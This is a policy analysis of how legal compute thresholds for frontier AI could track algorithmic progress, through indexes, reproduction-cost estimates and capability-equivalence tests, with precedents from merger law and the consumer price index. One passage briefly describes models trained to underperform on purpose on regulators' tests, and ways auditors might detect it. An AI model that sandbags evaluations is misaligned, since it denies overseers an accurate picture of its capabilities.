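The method also requires k to stay constant over time and across scales, but there is evidence that progress has been greater for large training runs than for small ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) used scores on a broad knowledge test to check whether the return to compute had changed between periods. The return was higher in every later period than in the first, but none of the differences was statistically significant. This mildly supports a constant k, though the regression could easily have missed a change.

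A drafter would also have to choose which models to measure progress by, a choice the researchers could leave open. The sixfold figure is based on the most capable models at each date. When Ho, Denain and colleagues instead followed the models with the highest b, those that got the most from their compute, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. The ninefold figure suits a compute threshold better, because the developer most likely to reach the target capability below the threshold is the most efficient one.

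How often the agency should update depends partly on how quickly a change in the trend becomes visible. The researchers simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of capability gains, and with moderate noise their method detected it within two to three months. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed, so a quarterly index would often move in response to noise. On real data, the method found a break in the trend in April 2024, after which frontier capability grew almost twice as fast. A yearly update would have been frequent enough to respond to that change.

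Scores on such a scale can change after publication. Epoch AI maintains a live version with different units, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Two months later, the LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) cited Epoch's score for the same model as 169, presumably after a revision. The post also quotes an older rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete. By the conversions in the Rosetta Stone paper, three points would then correspond to roughly a doubling of training compute. The effect on A would be smaller if the scores of other models had moved in the same direction.

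The statute therefore needs a cut-off date for the data. Corrections made after that date should change only future thresholds. Otherwise, a training run that was exempt when it finished could become a violation a year later.

### The estimates available in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and says that studies cannot rule out anything from twofold to sixfold. At the upper end, it says, the same capability could take 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That seems too low for the report's own range, because over four years a threefold yearly fall already comes to 81-fold, and a sixfold one to about 1,300-fold.

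Newer estimates differ even more. Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and said his answer might change from day to day. MIRI's two higher figures come from a more direct method. For each level of capability, its researcher drew a line through the models that each reached that level with less compute than any before. This avoids estimating k, but each line is based on only a handful of models. The median slope was 16-fold, and their weighted average was 60-fold.

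The most recent estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), combines four earlier ones to get about 2.5-fold a year. Half the weight is on the falling cost of running a model. That suits the paper's question, whether AI research can accelerate itself, but not a threshold on training. The other three estimates concern training and average just under twofold a year. One of them pulls that average down sharply because it counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, which come to about 9% a year.

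| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | A threshold of 10²⁶ after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| MIRI | Forecast from models of 2023–2025 | 20-fold (2 to 200) | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Bengio and colleagues | Review of earlier studies | 3-fold (2 to 6) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
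| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 10²⁵ |
| Tadepalli | Pool of training and running costs | 2.5-fold (1.5 to 7.5) | 4 × 10²⁵ |

The thresholds in the last column differ by a factor of eight after one year. Part of this gap reflects uncertainty, but part arises because the researchers measured different things, and a statute can reduce that part by defining A. If the law counts all training towards the threshold, as the EU AI Act's recitals do, A has to include progress in post-training. For that purpose the threefold figure is probably too low, since the data behind it end in 2023, before reasoning models arrived. The evidence for a figure between six and ten is more relevant but much noisier.

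### The case for measuring

Recomputing the threshold from measured progress means nobody has to predict that progress a decade ahead. Setting a fixed schedule means assuming one course of AI progress in advance, but Bengio and colleagues treat four as plausible up to 2030. In these scenarios, developed by the OECD, progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates.

Suppose the compute needed for the target capability falls threefold in 2027 and then stops falling. By January 2030, the eight-month schedule would have lowered the threshold to 4.4 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of the compute needed, and it would cover weaker models every year. An index would have reached the right level and stayed there. Now suppose instead that the compute needed falls tenfold a year from 2028. By January 2030, the schedule's threshold would be 13 times too high. An index using six-month-old data,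 with no projection, would be about three times too high on the day of its update.

Such a change of pace may already be under way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. The estimate concerns overall progress at one company, so it does not translate directly into A, but it is a good reason to doubt a rate of decline that legislators derived from the years before 2024.

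An index also lets people who disagree about the pace of future progress agree on a law. A legislator who expects progress to stall and one who expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall 20-fold each year could not agree on a halving time. Both could accept a rule that keeps the threshold at the same level of capability, since each expects the measurements to match their forecast.

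One objection is that people would argue about the method instead of the rate, and fewer people could follow that argument. The correction also depends on the quality of the measurement, which may be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A legislature could limit the damage by enacting the method together with the formula and capping how far the threshold may move in one update. A tenfold cap, for example, would limit the effect of a freak result while still letting the index follow any rate up to the one Ho thinks most likely.

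### Capability scores as a regulatory dial

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes something similar for a different kind of limit. American AI companies would have to devote a minimum share of their compute to serving outside customers, for example 70%, and another to safety research that they publish, for example 25%, which would leave less for making models more capable. The government would measure the capabilities of frontier models, including unreleased ones, with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and adjust the minimum shares accordingly. Some of the tests would stay private to make the score harder to game. A company might also train its models to underperform on purpose, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on AI research tasks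 and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs of such training.

The proposal gives no formula linking a score to a share, so the government would use its judgment where the index rule uses division. The proposal also needs less information than the index rule. A regulator can measure how capable models have become by testing them, but estimating A also requires each model's training compute, which the leading laboratories keep secret. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later paper by two of the same authors, proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute between uses, with an independent auditor checking the figures. An agency running an index would also need them to disclose the total compute used for each training run.

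ptd suggests a simpler link, a commitment to spend 25% of compute on safety by the time the index reaches 205. The record in November 2026 was 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held it.

### Merger thresholds and the consumer price index

Legislatures have tied legal thresholds to statistics for decades. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger in the United States to notify the government first. Congress originally set the main threshold at $15 million and left it there for 24 years, while inflation and economic growth pushed more and more ordinary deals above it. A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as conditions change, but with the opposite effect, because increasingly capable models fall below it.

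In 2000 Congress raised the figure to $50 million and ordered yearly adjustments, beginning in 2005, in line with gross national product, the total income of the country's residents and businesses. The calculation restarts from the base date each time:

threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year / GNP in fiscal year 2003).

The Federal Trade Commission announces the result each January, and it takes effect 30 days after official publication. The threshold for 2026 is $133.9 million. The threshold has also fallen, from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010, after the financial crisis, and from $94 million to $92 million in 2021, after the first year of the pandemic. Neither change required a vote in Congress. If the threshold changes while a deal is pending, the one in force when the deal closes applies.

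The arrangement causes little controversy largely because the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which has no stake in merger control, calculates GNP from a vast amount of data and for many purposes. Nobody produces A in that way. An agency would have to build the series itself or adopt one from a research group such as Epoch AI. Google DeepMind, which the threshold would cover, paid for Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* work.

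Even a well-funded official statistic can be wrong in the same direction for years. In 1995 the US Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to examine the consumer price index, which determines the yearly increases in Social Security pensions and, at that time, in income tax brackets. The Boskin Commission reported in December 1996 that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It attributed 0.6 points to new products and quality improvements that the index missed or picked up late, 0.4 to shoppers switching to goods whose prices had risen less, and 0.1 to shoppers moving to cheaper shops.

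A measure of AI progress has the same weakness with new products. It relies on a basket of tests, so when models learn to do something that none of the tests cover, the agency will understate progress until it adds one that does. Companies that train their models to do well on the tests in the basket bias the estimate upward.

The errors would also compound much faster. A bias of 1.1 points a year adds up to about 12% over a decade. If an agency's method leads it to consistently measure a threefold yearly fall as fourfold, the threshold will be about 18 times too low after ten years. Recalculating from the base date would not help, because the agency would be applying the same faulty method to the whole period.

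Correcting the price index was slow, and Congress never subtracted the 1.1 points. The Bureau of Labor Statistics changed its formula in 1999 to allow for some of the switching between goods, and in 2002 it began publishing a separate index that allows for more of it. Congress moved the income tax brackets to that index in 2017, 21 years after the commission reported, but left Social Security on the old one. Changing the index for Social Security would have meant smaller increases for pensioners.

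## Setting the threshold at the cost of reproducing a reference model

A regulator can also set general progress aside and estimate the required compute directly:

T(t) = Ĉ(R, t).

R is the reference model, and Ĉ(R, t) is the estimated compute needed to match it at time t. If the agency estimates 10²⁶ FLOP for 2027, 4 × 10²⁵ for 2028 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for 2029, those figures are the thresholds for those years. The agency makes each estimate from scratch, so if it discovers in late 2028 that the figure for that year should have been 2 × 10²⁵, it has no chain of updates to correct.

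### The argument for estimating the requirement itself

Under this rule the threshold error equals Ĉ(R, t) / C(R, t), so on the day of an update the only error in the threshold is the error in the latest estimate. Between updates the threshold becomes too lenient, as it does under an index. Unlike this rule, a schedule or an index also carries forward any error the legislature made in choosing T₀.

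A biased method also does less damage here than in an index. If the agency's method always gives twice the true requirement, the threshold stays at twice the correct level. In an index, a steady bias in the measured rate compounds every year.

The rule also avoids expressing progress as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older one. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The saving was about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2017. An agency running an index would have to pick one of these figures, whereas an agency using this rule would only have to estimate the compute needed to reach R's level.

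Some of the evidence is also hard to dispute. For example, once a developer has matched R with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it is clear that matching R does not require 10²⁵ FLOP.

The idea dates to at least 2024, when a proposal on LessWrong called for "efficiency-adjustable" reporting thresholds in response to President Biden's executive order. Regulators would choose a capability level and estimate the compute that baseline methods needed to reach it, for example 10²⁶ FLOP. A company would have to report if it used more compute than that, or if better methods let it reach the same capability with less. The proposal acknowledged that regulators would struggle to agree on baselines and would have to revise them as better methods became standard. It gave no formula, and its second trigger is a capability test. A reproduction-cost threshold serves the same aim with one number that a developer can check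 before training.

One reply was that complicated rules are harder to enforce, and that a reporting duty should cover the most powerful models of the day instead of every model above a fixed level of capability. This is an objection to lowering the threshold at all, so it applies equally to a schedule and an index.

### The AI Diffusion rule

American law briefly contained something close to this design. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule. It required a licence to export the weights, or trained parameters, of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, unless the developer had published those weights.

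The Bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. It therefore also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In the notation used here, the threshold was

T(t) = max(10²⁶, Ĉ(P, t)),

where P is the strongest published model at time t. This clause could raise the threshold above 10²⁶ but never lower it. P also changes with every stronger release, so the threshold would have followed the progress of open models and not a fixed capability. In January 2025 the Bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

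The same estimate affected fine-tuning. A company could train a published model further and keep the exemption if it added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the reproduction cost, whichever was higher. The percentage would have set the limit once the reproduction cost passed 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

The rule did not specify whose methods determine the number of operations "needed", although the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that proprietary methods let closed developers get more capability from the same compute. Suppose matching P takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations with public methods and 1.5 × 10²⁶ with a leading laboratory's secret ones. If the number were based on public methods, that laboratory could use 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that surpasses P and export that model without a licence, which would defeat the purpose of the exemption. If the number were based on the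 laboratory's own methods, the Bureau would need to know them.

Exporters could have classified their own models using official guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could have asked the Bureau. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but exporters never had to do either because the rule was withdrawn. The Bureau also issued new guidance, part of it dated 13 May, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump.

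### Whose cost, and which costs

A statute would have to specify whose compute requirement sets the threshold, which the Diffusion rule left open. Suppose a leading laboratory can match reference model R with 10²⁴ FLOP, the best public recipe takes 3 × 10²⁴, and a typical competent developer, who applies public methods less expertly, needs 5 × 10²⁴.

| Meaning of reproduction cost | Threshold | Who can match R below it |
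|---|---|---|
| Lowest achieved by anyone | 10²⁴ | Nobody |
| Lowest with public methods only | 3 × 10²⁴ | The leading laboratory |
| Typical competent developer | 5 × 10²⁴ | The laboratory and anyone who uses public methods well |

Setting the threshold at the least compute anyone has used to match R's capability suits a filter best, because no known method would then reach that capability below the threshold. But the agency would need confidential data to find that figure, and one mistaken report could lower the threshold for everyone.

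If the threshold is based only on public methods, outsiders can check the calculation and a company can contest it in court, but the threshold is too high for any developer whose methods are ahead of the public ones. If a laboratory is ℓ months ahead and the compute needed falls g-fold a year, the threshold is g^(ℓ/12) times too high for it. With a one-year lead, that is 3 times too high at the threefold rate and 6 times at the sixfold rate. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, observed that leading laboratories had begun to withhold information about their most advanced models. The more they withhold, the more slowly the threshold falls, while the compute they need keeps falling.

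A typical developer's cost is less sensitive to a single unusual result, but the agency has to decide which developers belong in the sample. If ten inexperienced companies entered the market, the median cost and the threshold could both rise, even though no existing developer had become less efficient. This measure is better suited to forecasting how widely a capability will spread than to setting a safety threshold.

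"Cost" could also be read as money, which would make the threshold fall much faster. CNAS projected that the dollar cost of training a model of a given capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. It estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight to nine months, which accounts for a 100- to 180-fold fall over that period. The remaining factor of roughly 6 to 10 comes from better and cheaper hardware, which a threshold in FLOP should leave out.

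The compute needed to reproduce a model might also include the search for a training recipe, not just the final run. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents searched for a better way to train a small language model. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on roughly 10,000 runs and shortened the best human recipe from 2,990 training steps to 2,930, a saving of 2%. Anyone who reads such a recipe afterwards can use it without repeating the search. The statutes count the compute of an individual model, so the estimate should normally exclude the search too.

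### Training on a stronger model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on text or other outputs from a stronger "teacher". The student may match R with very little training compute of its own, because much of the compute already went into training the teacher. The statute therefore has to specify whether a distilled model counts as a reproduction.

If a distilled model counts as a reproduction of R, and the agency includes only the student's training, the threshold falls to the cost of the cheapest student. That could be low enough to cover many small developers who train models from scratch that are far less capable than R. If distilled models do not count, the threshold stays at the cost of training without a teacher, and a student as capable as R can fall below it. New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models separately until its 2026 amendments.

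Counting the compute used to write the training text looks like a compromise, but it often changes little. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter. A teacher with 200 billion active parameters that writes 400 billion tokens therefore uses

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹¹) = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

That is small compared with a threshold of 10²⁵. Adding the teacher's training compute would make far more difference, but then every student of a very large teacher would count as a very large model, even if the student itself was small. The Diffusion rule counted fine-tuning but excluded "the collection and curation of the input training data", which probably left out the teacher's compute.

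The legislature should count a distilled model's compute the same way in the estimate as in the models it regulates. Otherwise the agency might derive the threshold from a student's compute alone, then add the teacher's when deciding whether a company had crossed it. It would probably be cleanest to exclude distilled models from the estimate and give them a separate trigger, such as a capability test for any model trained substantially on the outputs of a model above the threshold. Ho and colleagues also excluded distilled models in their Rosetta Stone paper, because compute from outside the final training run can distort the relationship between compute and capability.

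### Four ways to make the estimate

The most direct method is to train a model that matches R. The agency, or a contractor, needs R's scores, a training dataset, chips and a capable team. The team tests recipes at small scale, picks the best one, trains larger models until one matches R, and records how many operations that run used. The result is an upper bound on the compute needed, since a better team might have used less. The estimate will also be too high if the model overshoots R, or too low if the model gets a lucky score on a noisy test. Each attempt would cost about $10 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and $100 million at 10²⁶, based on MIRI's estimate of around $1 million for 10²⁴. The agency would also have built another model of the kind the law is meant to control.

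A cheaper option is to train a series of smaller models and extrapolate. The agency fits a scaling law, for example

L = E + aC^(−γ),

where L is the loss and E its irreducible part, C is the training compute, and a and γ are constants. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches R's loss, L_R:

Ĉ = (a / (L_R − E))^(1/γ).

Over a long extrapolation, a small error in γ causes a large error in the compute estimate. Suppose that matching R takes 100 times the compute of the largest test run and that the true γ is 0.10. Even if the agency has the right loss for that test run, it will estimate 66 times the compute if it puts γ at 0.11, and 167 times if it puts γ at 0.09. Loss is also only a rough stand-in for abilities such as programming, so the agency also needs to estimate test scores from loss.

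The agency also cannot build the estimate by measuring each new technique separately and multiplying the savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried this for a set of improvements and predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but models that combined them saved only 7.9-fold. A threshold based on the multiplied figure would be too low by a factor of 2.7. The agency should therefore test whole recipes, at several sizes as close to full scale as its budget allows.

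The agency can look for the released model that matches R with the least compute, without training anything itself. It collects scores and compute figures, discards models that fall short of R or that the statute excludes, and takes the smallest remaining compute figure. Where a developer has published the number of active parameters and training tokens, the agency can calculate compute with the 6ND formula. Models that match R with more compute do not affect the result. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than most estimates for GPT-4, so it does not show whether a developer could match GPT-4 with less compute.

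This method misses efficient models whose developers keep their compute secret. It also overstates the compute needed to match R when the matching model that used the least compute is much more capable than R. On the scale that Ho and colleagues constructed, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-4o, from 2024, scores 1.77. With their average return to compute, 0.168, a developer using GPT-4o's methods could have reached GPT-4's level with about 2.8 times less compute than GPT-4o used (e^(0.17/0.168)). With the returns they found in individual model families, the factor ranges from 2.3 to 4.1. An agency could make this correction, but it would then rely on the same uncertain constant as the benchmark-based index. Models trained to do well on the chosen tests make the method understate the compute needed, because they appear to match R when they do not.

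Developers have the best data. The law could require each large developer to report confidentially the compute and scores of its models, including smaller test models and intermediate versions saved during training. Auditors could check the reported compute against chip records. The agency would convert the reports to one method of counting, find the run that matched R with the least compute, and publish only the resulting threshold. Companies rarely train a new model to reach an old level of capability, so the agency would still have to extrapolate somewhat from these data. The published threshold might also reveal to rivals how efficient the leading laboratory is, and companies that expect a lower threshold to cost them money have an incentive to hide their best methods.

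A sensible agency would combine these sources. The cheapest verified public model gives a ceiling that anyone can check, and confidential reports can only lower it. Small test runs can show whether a surprisingly low report is plausible. Full retraining is worth the money mainly when the reference model is fairly cheap to retrain or the other evidence conflicts.

### GPT-2, a model that volunteers keep retraining

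The best-documented reproductions are of GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019, whose largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder, retrained it to a similar standard in 2024 and again in January 2026 with an open-source project called nanochat. According to Karpathy's comparison, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI trained the original on 32 specialised Google chips for a week at a cost of about $43,000, while the new run took 3.04 hours on eight Nvidia H100s and cost about $73. The new model scored higher than the original on CORE, an average over 22 tests.

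Karpathy concluded that the cost was falling about 2.5-fold a year. That figure is in dollars, and a compute threshold needs FLOP. The log of the January run gives 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For 2019 the compute has to come from an estimate, because OpenAI did not publish the number of tokens. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a later analysis from the team behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, uses 100 billion tokens, which gives

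6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (10¹¹) = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

| Training run | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | About 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | About $43,000 |
| Karpathy, 2024 | About 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | $672 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About $73 |

Between 2019 and 2026, the dollar cost of reproducing the reference model fell about 590-fold, but the compute required fell only about 21-fold. That is about 1.5-fold a year, or a halving about every 19 months. The remaining factor of 28 came from cheaper chips and from getting more useful work out of each one. A dollar bought about 2 × 10¹⁶ useful operations in 2019 and 6 × 10¹⁷ in 2026. If a legislature had applied the 2.5-fold annual fall in dollar cost to a threshold in FLOP, the threshold would have ended up 28 times too low.

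The 2019 figure is the main source of error. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* says the amount of training text could be three times larger or smaller, which would put the total fall in compute between 7-fold and 62-fold, or 1.3- to 1.8-fold a year. Compute also fell unevenly, by about threefold in the first five years and about sevenfold in the next two, although the 2024 comparison used a single test, HellaSwag, and the 2026 one used CORE.

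Switching datasets can by itself change the estimate. On nanochat's leaderboard, the record training time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02 in March 2026, when contributors moved to a different training dataset. If the chips worked equally efficiently in both runs, compute fell by 27% in one update. Part of that drop may be because the new model exceeded GPT-2's score by less than the earlier one had.

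The time needed to train GPT-2's smallest version, with 124 million parameters, has fallen even faster. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how Karpathy retrained it on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The equivalent time on eight of the newer H100s was 45 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Volunteers then competed to reach a fixed loss in the least time, cutting it to 3 minutes by January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year.

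Because the hardware stayed the same, nearly all of this was a reduction in compute. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes only a factor of about 1.1 to other software improvements. The compute requirement fell roughly 15-fold in less than a year and then barely moved for six months. An agency that drew a yearly rate from the first period would have expected another 15-fold fall. The sudden drop reflects when people started to compete as much as when better methods became possible. A reproduction-cost threshold has the same problem, because the lowest demonstrated cost depends on how hard people have tried to reduce it.

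In the same analysis, the fall from 2019 to 2026 is about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size fixed, and about 2.2-fold once better data and better use of data are included. Some of the volunteers' tricks work only for very small models, and other methods save more at larger scales, so it isn't safe to apply either rate to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

### A model in the class of GPT-4

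GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is closer to what a legislature might choose. OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares it with three later models. Their compute is calculated as 6ND, using the parameter counts and approximate token counts their developers published. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, is included only as a rough check that the models are similarly capable.

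| Model | Release | Training compute | MMLU score | Yearly fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 86.4% | |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 86.1% | 1.9-fold |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 87.1% | 2.8-fold |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 84.8% | 6.3-fold |

Of these models, DeepSeek-V3 used the least training compute to clearly reach GPT-4's score. Its total implies that the compute needed to reach that score fell about 2.8-fold a year, halving every eight months. If the estimate of GPT-4's compute is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the rate could be between 1.9- and 4.2-fold a year.

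That is probably still too slow, because DeepSeek-V3 is better than the original GPT-4 at mathematics and programming. If its lead over GPT-4 is as large as GPT-4o's on the Rosetta Stone scale, a developer using the same methods could have matched GPT-4 with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the compute needed would have fallen about fivefold a year. A reasonable estimate from these models is a three- to fivefold fall each year, though twofold and sevenfold are both hard to rule out.

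The threshold depends heavily on how the statute treats distillation. Microsoft trained Phi-4 largely on text generated by other models. If the statute counted Phi-4 as a reproduction, and accepted a score slightly below GPT-4's, the threshold at the end of 2024 would have been 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of the figure from DeepSeek-V3. Alibaba and DeepSeek also used some synthetic data, so a statute that excluded Phi-4 for its synthetic data would have to set a limit on how much a model could use.

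The list is also limited because some developers do not publish their training compute. GPT-4o mini, at 1.66, is the later model closest to GPT-4 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, but OpenAI has not published its compute. If training it took less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the true threshold was already lower than any public evidence from models trained without heavy distillation could show.

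## When another model counts as equivalent to the reference model

A reproduction-cost threshold depends on which later models count as matching the reference model R. If the agency looks for the lowest training compute that anyone has needed, the threshold is

T(t) = min F(M), over all models M that exist at time t and match R,

where F(M) is the training compute of M. A looser test of matching admits more models, so it can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. Being generous about what counts as a match therefore makes the law stricter, because more training runs exceed the threshold.

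The law's definition of capability equivalence determines whether a model matches R. Despite the word "equivalence", the test should be one-sided. A model that outperforms R at everything shows that developers can reach R's level, but a test that required equal scores would exclude it. Statisticians call the one-sided version non-inferiority. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines this to mean that a method may be worse than the one it is compared with, but by less than a margin the testers fixed before seeing the data.

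### Four possible definitions

In the table, L is the loss on a fixed body of text, θ is a model's position on a combined capability scale such as the one from Ho and colleagues, and s_j is the score on task j. The margins are ε and m_j.

| Definition | M matches R if |
|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | L(M) ≤ L(R) + ε |
| Combined scale | θ(M) ≥ θ(R) − ε |
| Every listed task | s_j(M) ≥ s_j(R) − m_j for every task j on a general list |
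| Dangerous tasks | s_j(M) ≥ s_j(R) − m_j for every task j that represents a danger the law targets |

Pretraining loss is a better guide to ability than compute. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted test scores for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The scores followed the same curve for all three sizes when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they followed different curves when plotted against compute. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found a single curve across several model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of training text.

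Equal loss is a much less reliable sign of equal capability when the models come from rival companies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that equal loss means equal capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but companies train on different data. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) found that open models with the same loss performed differently on the tasks it tested. Even with shared data, *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that when models differed in a single training setting, the one with the lower loss sometimes did worse on later tasks.

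The loss definition does not work for reasoning models. Developers train a model to reason after pretraining, so its pretraining loss does not reflect the improvement. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) cites an estimate that, on certain benchmarks, an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. A reasoning model could therefore perform much better than R in practice and still have a higher pretraining loss.

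A combined scale can include the effects of all training, but it lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. A model could match R by being much better at programming while knowing almost no biology. Real models do specialise. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than a combined scale predicted, and worse on one that involves images. The choice of tests also determines how much each skill counts, sometimes by accident. For example, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight.

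Requiring M to do at least as well as R on every listed task rules out such trade-offs, but it can reject models that are clearly better overall. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set. A model can also fail by chance. If M is exactly as good as R on ten tasks, and each test has an independent 80% chance of showing that M is as good, M will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. A long list therefore keeps the threshold too high, and a legislature that wants this definition should probably group the tasks into a few broad areas and compare scores by area.

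Judging equivalence by a list of dangerous tasks comes closest to the purpose of the law, but it doesn't work if R is bad at those tasks. If R fails nearly all of them, a tiny model that does the same counts as a match, and the threshold falls to almost nothing. The threshold also falls for every general-purpose model if a developer matches R on a list of biology tasks by training a small, cheap model on little else. The legislature could avoid both problems by choosing a reference model that does well on the dangerous tasks and by counting only general-purpose models as reproductions.

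### A small model that is strong in mathematics and weak in biology

Suppose model G matches R in every area and took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A smaller model, S, took 8 × 10²³. The scores are invented.

| Area | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 80% |
| Coding | 70% | 70% |
| Factual knowledge | 75% | 55% |
| Biology | 65% | 45% |

The agency allows a margin of 5 points and, for simplicity, uses a plain average of test scores as its combined scale. If the four areas have equal weight, S is 10 points behind R and does not match it. If eight of the ten tests are in mathematics and coding, with one each in knowledge and biology, S is only 4 points behind and does match. Such an imbalance is realistic, since Ho and colleagues think their own collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

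| Definition | Does S match R? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | Probably not, since predicting such text takes factual knowledge | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Combined scale, four areas weighted equally | No | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Combined scale, mostly mathematics and coding | Yes | 8 × 10²³ |
| Every listed task | No | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Dangerous tasks in biology | No | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Dangerous tasks in hacking | Yes, if its coding skill carries over | 8 × 10²³ |

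The two thresholds differ by a factor of about six, equivalent to 20 months of progress if the compute required falls threefold each year. Neither is satisfactory. At 8 × 10²³ FLOP, the law would cover a developer who uses ordinary methods and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a general model that is worse than R in all four areas. At 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, S would be exempt even though it may be as useful to a hacker as R.

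One solution is to tie each threshold to a particular duty. A run above 8 × 10²³ FLOP would require a cybersecurity evaluation, and a run above 5 × 10²⁴ would require a biological one as well. That means estimating two reproduction costs instead of one, but a small model that is good at coding would no longer trigger biological testing for everyone.

### Margins and the burden of proof

The choice of margin can decide whether a model counts as equivalent. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested whether a system built on non-reasoning models could match Claude Opus 4.6 at turning written instructions into workflows. Its results established a match within 7 points but not within 5. An agency free to pick the margin after seeing such results could choose the threshold it wanted, so the margin should be set in the statute or in a rule that the agency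 issues before testing.

With the average return to compute that Ho and colleagues found, 0.168, a margin of ε on the combined scale lets a model count as equivalent to R with e^(ε/0.168) times less compute than a full match would take. A margin of 0.05 lowers the threshold by a factor of about 1.3, and a margin of 0.1 lowers it by about 1.8. The legislature could choose the largest error in the threshold that it would accept and calculate the margin from that.

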